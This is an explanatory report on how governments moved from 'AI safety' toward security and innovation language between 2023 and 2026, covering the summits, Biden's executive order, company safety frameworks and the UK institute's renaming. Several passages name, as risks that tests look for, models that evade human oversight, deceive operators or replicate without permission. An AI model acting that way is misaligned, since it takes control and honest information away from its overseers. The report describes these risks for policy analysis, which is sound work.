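# The retreat from safety language in national AI policy after 2024

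## What governments meant by AI safety before 2025

In 2023 and 2024, governments usually called their work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence "AI safety". Under that name, the United Kingdom and the United States founded public institutes to test the most capable AI models, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration at an international summit. From early 2025, several governments began to favor other words, mainly security, innovation and competitiveness. Some renamed their institutes, and some repealed or postponed rules. Whether they also stopped dealing with certain risks depends on what their AI safety work had covered.

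Before 2025, governments used "AI safety" to cover three kinds of harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of their developers and users in ways people cannot readily stop. Social harms, such as discrimination, disinformation and privacy violations, come from the ordinary use of AI. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a UK government paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, lists all three in one sentence as risks of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

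British policy dealt with social harms before it turned to frontier safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of that policy, describes a decade in which some researchers warned of catastrophe while legislators worked on bias, privacy and the power of large technology companies. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. By 2021 ministers were calling their light-touch approach to technology regulation "pro-innovation". The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened doubts about whether that approach was enough, and the safety institute and the summit followed within a year. So the language of innovation was already established when the government took up frontier safety.

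### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

The United States and China both took part in the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, first addresses AI already in use in housing, employment, health and justice, and affirms that fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content need attention. It then describes "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, where harm could come from intentional misuse or from unintended problems of control when a system does not follow human intent. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation, and thought "serious, even catastrophic, harm" possible.

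The Bletchley Declaration was not binding. The signatories resolved to cooperate, encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities, and accepted that national approaches would differ. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The declaration recognised social harms, but the joint agenda at the end deals only with frontier risk.

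One result was a shared scientific assessment, which the UK government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair. The full version, by 96 experts, appeared as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It covered malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society such as lost jobs and privacy. It placed bias and loss of control in the same chapter, as two kinds of malfunction.

South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Inclusivity meant spreading the benefits of AI between and within countries. In an annex, the leaders said they aimed to develop an international network to advance the science of AI safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries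 and the EU issued a longer statement with a section on each of the three goals, but China signed neither this statement nor the declaration.

The ministers were more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley signatories had been. Their statement, which the Australian government reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names two dangerous capabilities. A model might give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would be severe and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

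Social harms received less attention. The ministers wrote about guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks" and mentioned privacy, but the words "bias", "discrimination" and "disinformation" do not appear in any of the three Seoul texts. Governments were therefore already naming fewer social harms and giving more room to economic aims while "safe" still came first in the declaration's title.

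Sixteen companies made their own promises at Seoul in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which is archived in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would define when a severe risk became intolerable, how the company would check whether a model was approaching that threshold, and what it would do then. The company would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

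No government had promised as much at either summit. But the companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and could change their approach if they publicly explained why. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments.

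### The first mandates of the two institutes

The British AI Safety Institute (AISI), which has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, grew out of a research team named the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out its mandate in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, by testing advanced systems, doing research and sharing information. The department listed four areas for the first tests:

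- Dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that could help malicious people with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, weapons acquisition or large disinformation campaigns.
- Societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to trust in institutions.
- System safety and security, or how well a model's safeguards hold up against people determined to break them.
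- Loss of control, for which testers would look for the ability to deceive operators, to replicate without help and to adapt when humans try to intervene.

The institute had no power to compel anyone. The department said the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its access to models depended on companies' goodwill. Leading companies had pledged priority access to the Taskforce, and the department said it would seek the same for the new institute. The institute was, however, well funded. The government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce, and it promised to maintain funding at the 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show the need. The institute also received priority use of the national computing facilities for AI research.

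Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, during her visit to Britain for the Bletchley summit. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) says the institute would write guidelines and benchmarks for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities" and run its own tests. It would also prepare technical guidance for regulators on algorithmic discrimination, privacy, transparency and watermarking, which marks AI-generated content to show its origin. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) adds standards for the safety, security and testing of models to the institute's tasks. Neither announcement mentions loss of control,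 although "dangerous capabilities" is broad enough to include it.

By May 2024 the institute had a leadership team and a strategy, which NIST summarised in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The strategy's two principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. A year after the institute was founded, its consortium of outside organisations had about 280 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

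The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advised the president, heard evidence in March 2024 on how broadly the new institute should interpret "safety". In *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), the committee described AI safety as "expansive". It included risks from bias and discrimination to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophe, and covered simple automated decision systems as well as frontier models. The members reasoned that safety depends on where and how people use a system. A language model can make no technical error and still do harm when a criminal uses it to write phishing messages. They also cited a finding that 86 per cent of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do, rather than how people interacted with it or how it affected society.

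The committee recommended that the institute avoid concentrating on one kind of risk at the expense of the rest. However, it considered the evidence better for some risks than for others, and described the evidence for catastrophic risks, as of May 2024, as largely speculative.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden went further than the summits and the institutes by trying to place a legal duty on developers. He signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). A later order revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

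Biden opened his 2023 executive order on AI by warning of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers and threats to national security. One of the order's eight guiding principles was that AI must be safe and secure. Others covered workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, and innovation and competition.

The main provisions on frontier models in Biden's order applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such a risk: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; it might automatically find and exploit software weaknesses across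 many targets; or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from companies developing such models. The companies were to report their training plans, their protection against intruders, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, the reports were to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

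Developers need to know before training whether the reporting duty will apply, so the order used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for capability. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if their theoretical maximum speed reached 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, enough to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days. The Secretary of Commerce was to replace these provisional thresholds with better technical criteria.

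Companies had to inform the government but did not need permission to release a model. The reporting duty also covered the three kinds of harm unevenly. The definition that triggered the reports included both misuse and loss of control, while Biden's principles addressed discrimination and privacy mainly through the enforcement of existing law and the conduct of federal agencies.

### Safety and security

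In ordinary engineering, safety and security are different problems. A safety engineer asks how a bridge or an aircraft might fail through wear, faulty design, bad weather or human error. A security engineer assumes an opponent who looks for weak points and tries another when one is closed. Because attackers respond to the defences they meet, past attacks are a poorer guide to future ones than past accidents, which are a fair guide to later accidents. NAIAC drew on the older safety tradition when it cited the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907 and the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, where organisations failed as well as equipment.

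In 2023, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, "deliberate or accidental". It defined AI security as the protection of AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. Under these definitions, a terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen is a safety problem, while a thief who copies the chatbot's weights is a security problem. The department put both within the AI Safety Institute's remit. Biden used "security" more broadly, to include protecting the country as well as the model, and counted dangers from biotechnology among AI's security risks. When a government replaces "safety" with "security", the new word may therefore have either the narrower British meaning or Biden's broader one.

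In AI, safety and security overlap. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons as a safety measure, but keeping users from defeating those refusals with carefully worded prompts is a security problem. Someone who steals a model's weights can also retrain it until it no longer refuses. Loss of control begins as a malfunction, with no outside attacker, but people running a system that deceives them still need security tools such as isolation, monitoring and restricted access.

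If officials rewrite an AI safety mandate around hostile actors, it will still cover misuse, and it may cover loss of control, depending on the drafting. Social harms such as discrimination are the most likely to be dropped, because a biased hiring program has no attacker behind it and may work exactly as its makers intended.

### Label, scope, force and capacity

Four terms help to separate a change of words from a change of policy. The *label* is the word a government uses for its AI risk work, such as "safety", "security" or "innovation". *Scope* is the types of risk that a mandate, law or agreement names or plainly includes. *Force* is the legal weight of that coverage, which may be a binding duty with sanctions, a voluntary agreement like the company commitments at Seoul, or a statement of intent like the Bletchley Declaration. *Capacity* is the staff, money, expertise and access to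 models that a body has to act on a risk. Capacity is often the hardest to judge from outside, because governments publish mandates more readily than staffing figures or the terms on which companies share their models.

Suppose a country has an Institute for AI Safety whose mandate covers misuse, loss of control and discrimination. By law, it can test any frontier model before release and fine developers who refuse. A new minister renames it the National AI Security Centre but leaves its legal powers, mandate and budget unchanged, so the staff continue to test the same models for the same dangers. If the minister had also removed discrimination from the mandate, the institute would have stopped covering that risk but kept its full protections against the other two.

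A neighbouring country has an identical institute and keeps its name. Its parliament repeals the institute's power to fine, and the finance ministry cuts the staff to fifteen. The mandate still lists all three risks, but the biologists have left and two of the largest developers no longer submit their models. Counting how often ministers used the word "safety" would show a retreat in the first country but not in the second.

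## The summits in Paris and New Delhi

The organisers of the Seoul summit had already left "safety" out of its name, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, pointed out. France called its own event the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came, whereas the British had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The main themes were innovation and investment, culture, the environment, and wider access to AI, including in poorer countries.

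The French government wanted to attract investors. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with €200 billion for Europe. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission was to add the other €50 billion. Macron advertised France's nuclear power stations as a source of electricity for data centres with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on President Trump's "drill, baby, drill". According to OpenAI executives cited in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), government leaders in private meetings talked more about getting data centres built than about safety.

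The hosts did talk about some risks. Milmo (2025) reported in *'Engine of inequality'* that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for AI, opened the summit with a speech on the energy and resources AI consumes, and called AI's current course unsustainable. The head of an international trade union federation warned that AI might displace many millions of workers within five years. Macron defended regulation, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

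Catastrophic risks were taken much less seriously. Bouverot dismissed existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a highly critical article in an AI policy publication. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank.

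### Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance used the summit for his first speech abroad. He told the leaders that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He then made four points:

- The United States would keep its AI technology the "gold standard" and be the preferred partner of other countries.
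- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to remain free of ideological bias, and the United States would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship.
- AI policy should favour workers, because AI would make people more productive and would not replace them.

Vance was especially critical of European law. He accused the EU of policing opinion through its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and of burdening small firms with its data protection rules. He also argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit companies that already dominated the market. In their commentary *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought this a fair concern, since large companies had often called for regulation themselves. But they doubted that the Trump administration would act against market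 power in other ways.

Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read*), but he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (The Daily Signal, *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). His speech made safety a lower priority without saying which risks the United States would stop working on. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI three weeks earlier, so Vance was explaining to foreign governments a change that had already begun at home.

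### The statement and the two refusals

The summit's main text was a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The signatories listed six priorities: access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; sustainability; and international cooperation. They also announced a platform, founded by nine countries, to support public-interest AI projects. They backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study its energy use.

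The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in the version released on 11 February, lists 57 countries, including China and India. It also lists the United Nations, the European Commission, several other international bodies, some research institutes and campaign groups, and one AI company, Hugging Face. Other published country counts reach 60 or 61, in one case because the total includes regional blocs.

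The United States and the United Kingdom, which had founded the first AI safety institutes, refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* notes that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines were also missing from the list of signatories. Six of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration were therefore absent.

The American government gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *The Times* reported during the summit that the United States had demanded a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, in RUSI's *What Comes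 After the Paris AI Summit?*. The final statement does not mention existential risk, but it has a paragraph on AI and energy and cites UN General Assembly resolutions.

American pressure is not necessarily the reason existential risk is missing. The French organisers were themselves sceptical of the idea, and a French government commission had called such risks hypothetical in 2024. The paragraph on safety was also final before the summit opened, as it is the same in the draft that EU governments received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

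Britain objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's office added that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and denied that it was following the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated Britain's explanation to the House of Lords two weeks later. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, then told Parliament that Britain had tried to negotiate wording that balanced opportunity with security but had not reached agreement on every part. Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation as Vallance in a letter to a peer in July.

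Not everyone believed the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the refusal to alignment with the United States and a long-standing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Still, the gap ministers pointed to does exist, as the statement has nothing on weapons, cyberattacks or national security. Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on cybersecurity and sustainability. A wish to stay close to Washington and a real objection to the text could both have played a part.

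### What the Paris text left out

A search of the Paris statement for the older safety vocabulary would show little sign of a retreat, although CSIS concluded that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. "Safe" occurs twice in the statement and "safety" four times, including in a sentence that praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing "international cooperation on AI safety". The signatories also wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety".

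The Paris statement mentions neither severe misuse nor loss of control, although both appear in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It uses the word "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", a broad term that includes disinformation.

The Paris statement dropped almost all mention of testing. The Bletchley signatories said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to ensure their safety, including through tests and evaluations. The Seoul ministers went further and recognised a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines through their safety institutes, according to the Australian government's copy of their statement. The Paris statement does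 not mention the institutes or the testing of frontier models. Its nearest equivalent is the word "audit", in a list of things the new public-interest platform will support.

The signatories "note[d]" in passing the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the earlier summits, but neither asked whether the companies had kept them nor set a new deadline.

The Paris statement is, however, broader than the Seoul texts on social harms. It covers information integrity, market concentration, working conditions, gender equality, consumer protection and unequal access to AI, though it does not mention bias or discrimination by name. The governments at Paris kept the label but removed severe misuse and loss of control from its scope, and they gave more space to the economic and social effects of AI.

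### The company frameworks and the scientific report

Most of the sixteen companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit did not fully keep their promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's agency for communications technology (ITU, 2025), cites a tracker that civil-society researchers released after the deadline. The researchers found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025), which produced the tracker, named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among those that had missed at least part of the promise.

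Companies that had published frameworks had no opportunity to discuss them in the main programme. According to CSIS, none presented its framework at the summit, and they used the stage to show new products instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that other organisations hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around Paris. The governments had set a public deadline at Seoul, but they did not examine the results together when it arrived.

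By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced safety frameworks, more than half of them during that year, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The frameworks mainly covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously, which the Paris statement did not mention. Of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then, eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

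A published framework may also commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The researchers often found the wording too vague to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. They said low scores might be natural in such a young field.

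The *International AI Safety Report* appeared about a week before the Paris summit. The UK government records that it "was presented" there, but Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh both wrote that the organisers had moved the discussion of it to a back room. These accounts are compatible, since the report could have been presented at a side event. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit Report*, which was more sympathetic to the summit, called the scientists' work "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's pragmatic approach to safety, which favoured "tools not rules". The summit statement does not mention the report, though the statement's signatories reaffirmed plans for a separate scientific panel on AI under the United Nations.

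### Criticism of the Paris summit

Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the scientific report, said AI posed major risks that leaders needed to take much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity and wanted the next summit to focus on the risks of AI, rapid economic change and democracies' lead in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, had urged countries not to sign. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long worked on controlling AI, told Transformer that failing to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

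These critics assumed that a summit series begun at Bletchley should continue with Bletchley's subject. Tasioulas and colleagues instead welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights and work. But they too called the summit a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* also defends the change. It presents "AI safety" as a vague term that politicians adopted so they could discuss real risks while reassuring people who feared human extinction. But the essay counts national security, cybersecurity and disinformation among the real risks, and the Paris signatories addressed only disinformation. If they had only wanted to avoid speculation about extinction, they could have dropped loss of control and still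 mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The French government argued that safety helps people to accept AI. Before the summit, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption" in a UK government press release about the scientific report, and said that the report's findings would inform the discussions in Paris. Macron's defence of regulation and Bouverot's warning about energy also show that the hosts still worried about harm. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that later signed the statement, told Axios that "the right conversations" were taking place even if the official results were modest. These points rebut the charge that France ignored risk altogether, but they do not explain why the governments abandoned the work on severe-risk thresholds that they had planned at Seoul.

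Some officials and researchers concluded that the summits were no longer the right place for that work. CSIS heard from European officials who were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing bodies, such as those of the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the next summit back towards Bletchley's aims. He proposed a separate process for the most advanced models, which he thought the United States would accept more readily because it would not require society-wide regulation.

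### The New Delhi summit

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the five-day summit was the first of the series in the global South, and put the accompanying investment at $200 billion. The second edition of the scientific report, again led by Bengio, had come out on 3 February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its publishers said in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026) that its findings would inform the discussions in India.

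The summit's declaration does not mention the report. It has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called *chakras*: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. For most of these, the signatories took note of a voluntary platform, charter or set of principles. The full text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "risk".

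The relevant part of the declaration is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". Governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. They also wrote that it was important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects", but did not specify these aspects or define security, which could mean protecting a model from theft or a country from attack. The passage does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or tests of frontier models. The signatories did welcome a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. Developers could use such benchmarks to test for dangerous capabilities, but the signatories did not ask them to.

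The text also leaves out social harms, with no mention of bias, discrimination, privacy, disinformation or human rights. The signatories acknowledged AI's growing demand for energy and the need to retrain workers, but they treated both mainly as conditions for spreading the technology. The governments at New Delhi therefore not only dropped a word but also stopped naming most of the social concerns that had partly replaced catastrophic risk in Paris.

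| Summit text | Catastrophic risks named | Testing of models | Company commitments | Social harms named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Tests by developers; better testing tools for governments | None; signatories encourage openness | Bias, privacy, deceptive content, disinformation |
| Seoul, 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Outside evaluations; shared datasets and guidelines | Leaders note the new promises by sixteen companies | Privacy |
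| Paris, 2025 | None | None for frontier models | Earlier promises noted; none added | Information integrity, market concentration, effects on work, energy use |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Only "benchmarks" in a voluntary collection of tools | General support for voluntary measures | Almost none; energy demand and retraining appear as practical needs |

The New Delhi declaration had wider support than any of the earlier texts. The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Other counts differ slightly. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's state broadcaster, gives 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

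The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign at Paris, thus accepted a text with even less on risk. The American signature is easy to reconcile with the objections that newspapers had reported, since the New Delhi declaration does not mention the United Nations or diversity and treats energy as a matter of efficiency. Britain's is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. Its ministers had found too little on national security in the Paris statement, and the New Delhi text has no more on specific threats, although it uses the word "security".

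The New Delhi declaration also gives no host or date for another summit, and its signatories promised only "continued cooperation" on their shared aims. The Bletchley signatories had looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and the leaders at Seoul had named France as the next host. The Paris statement listed several coming events, including a summit in Kigali and a conference on AI ethics in Thailand, but not the Indian summit.

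### Declarations and national policy

None of the four texts binds a government. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records member states' approval of the Paris statement as the "Approval of an NBI", or non-binding instrument. All delegations voted in favour. The statement did not mention systemic risks from the most capable models, but the vote did not change the EU's AI Act, which imposes legal duties concerning those risks.

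American policy also changed independently of summit texts. President Biden's administration joined the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, but his successor revoked the reporting duty for developers without having to withdraw from anything. A year later the United States signed at New Delhi, which did not oblige it to cover any risk. Finding out whether a country has stopped dealing with a danger therefore requires looking at its laws, institutes and budgets.

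Even so, a declaration can start work that later gains force. Bletchley led to a scientific report that is now in its second edition, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The Seoul commitments gave outsiders a deadline and a list of promises to judge companies by. Stelling and colleagues observe that legislators have since begun to build the resulting voluntary frameworks into legal reporting requirements.

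That kind of influence depends on governments returning to what they agreed. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains any of the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. The plan was voluntary, so no government broke a legal obligation by letting it lapse.

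## The British institute's change from safety to security

Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. Three days after the summit, on 14 February, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work would not change, but his department announced the same day that the institute would not focus on bias, which had been part of its mandate since 2023.

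Kyle used "security" more broadly than his department had in 2023. He meant protecting the country and its citizens, including from criminals and hostile states that use AI. In 2023, the department had counted most of that work as safety.

### The documents of February 2025

Kyle and his department explained the change in four texts. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, both appeared on 14 February. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He also made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025).

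In all four texts, Kyle or his department announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its subjects would include the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. They also described work with defence and security bodies, notably the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. In Munich, Kyle added that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

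The texts differ more in how they treat bias and loss of control.

| Text | Bias | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" | No mention |
| Speech, 14 February | Staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" | Staff want to understand how AI could undermine human control; losing control "would be catastrophic" |
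| Letter, 24 February | The institute will not focus on it; other programmes in the department deal with it | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
| Written statement, 24 February | The institute's work "doesn't centre on" it; other programmes deal with it | Risks may come "from the models themselves", and the institute will be critical to dealing with them |

In the press release, the government presented the exclusion of bias as a decision about the future that would make the institute's focus "clearer than ever". In the written statement, Kyle presented it as no change, because the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Kyle's account does not fit the founding mandate, which included testing models for biased outputs and discrimination. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*,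 Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

Kyle gave the institute no new powers, so its legal position stayed as it had been in 2023, when the department said the institute was not a regulator. He told the Munich audience that the institute's tests were "not a barrier to market access" and would not block innovation.

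### Criticism and the chair's answer

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the decision "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development".

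Meyer (2025) went further in the *Fortune* article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, writing that the institute was no longer watching societal risks and no longer appeared to be focusing on "AI running amok". The article first went online at midnight British time. Meyer quoted from the press release, in which every example of a risk involves people misusing AI. Kyle's speech later that day contradicted Meyer's claim about loss of control.

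Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had answered the critics in advance in the press release: "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". His claim has some support. The institute's first published tests, in the spring of 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of models' safeguards, and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of its posts with short summaries, goes back to February 2024. None of the summaries mentions bias or discrimination, even those from before the renaming.

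But the institute had planned to work on more than security. By February 2024 it had appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts, according to the UK government. In November 2024 it still listed "the impacts on society" among the five subjects of its tests. Meyer noted that it had also invited grant applications on AI that might reinforce biases in transport or emergency services. Hogarth was right about the institute's main subject, but bias had been a smaller part of its plans, and Kyle removed it.

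### Misuse research after the renaming

The AI Security Institute set out its new programme in May 2025 in *Our Research Agenda*, which still described the institute's field as "AI safety and security". The agenda lists six areas of risk: cyberattacks, dual-use science (including chemistry and biology), crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence.

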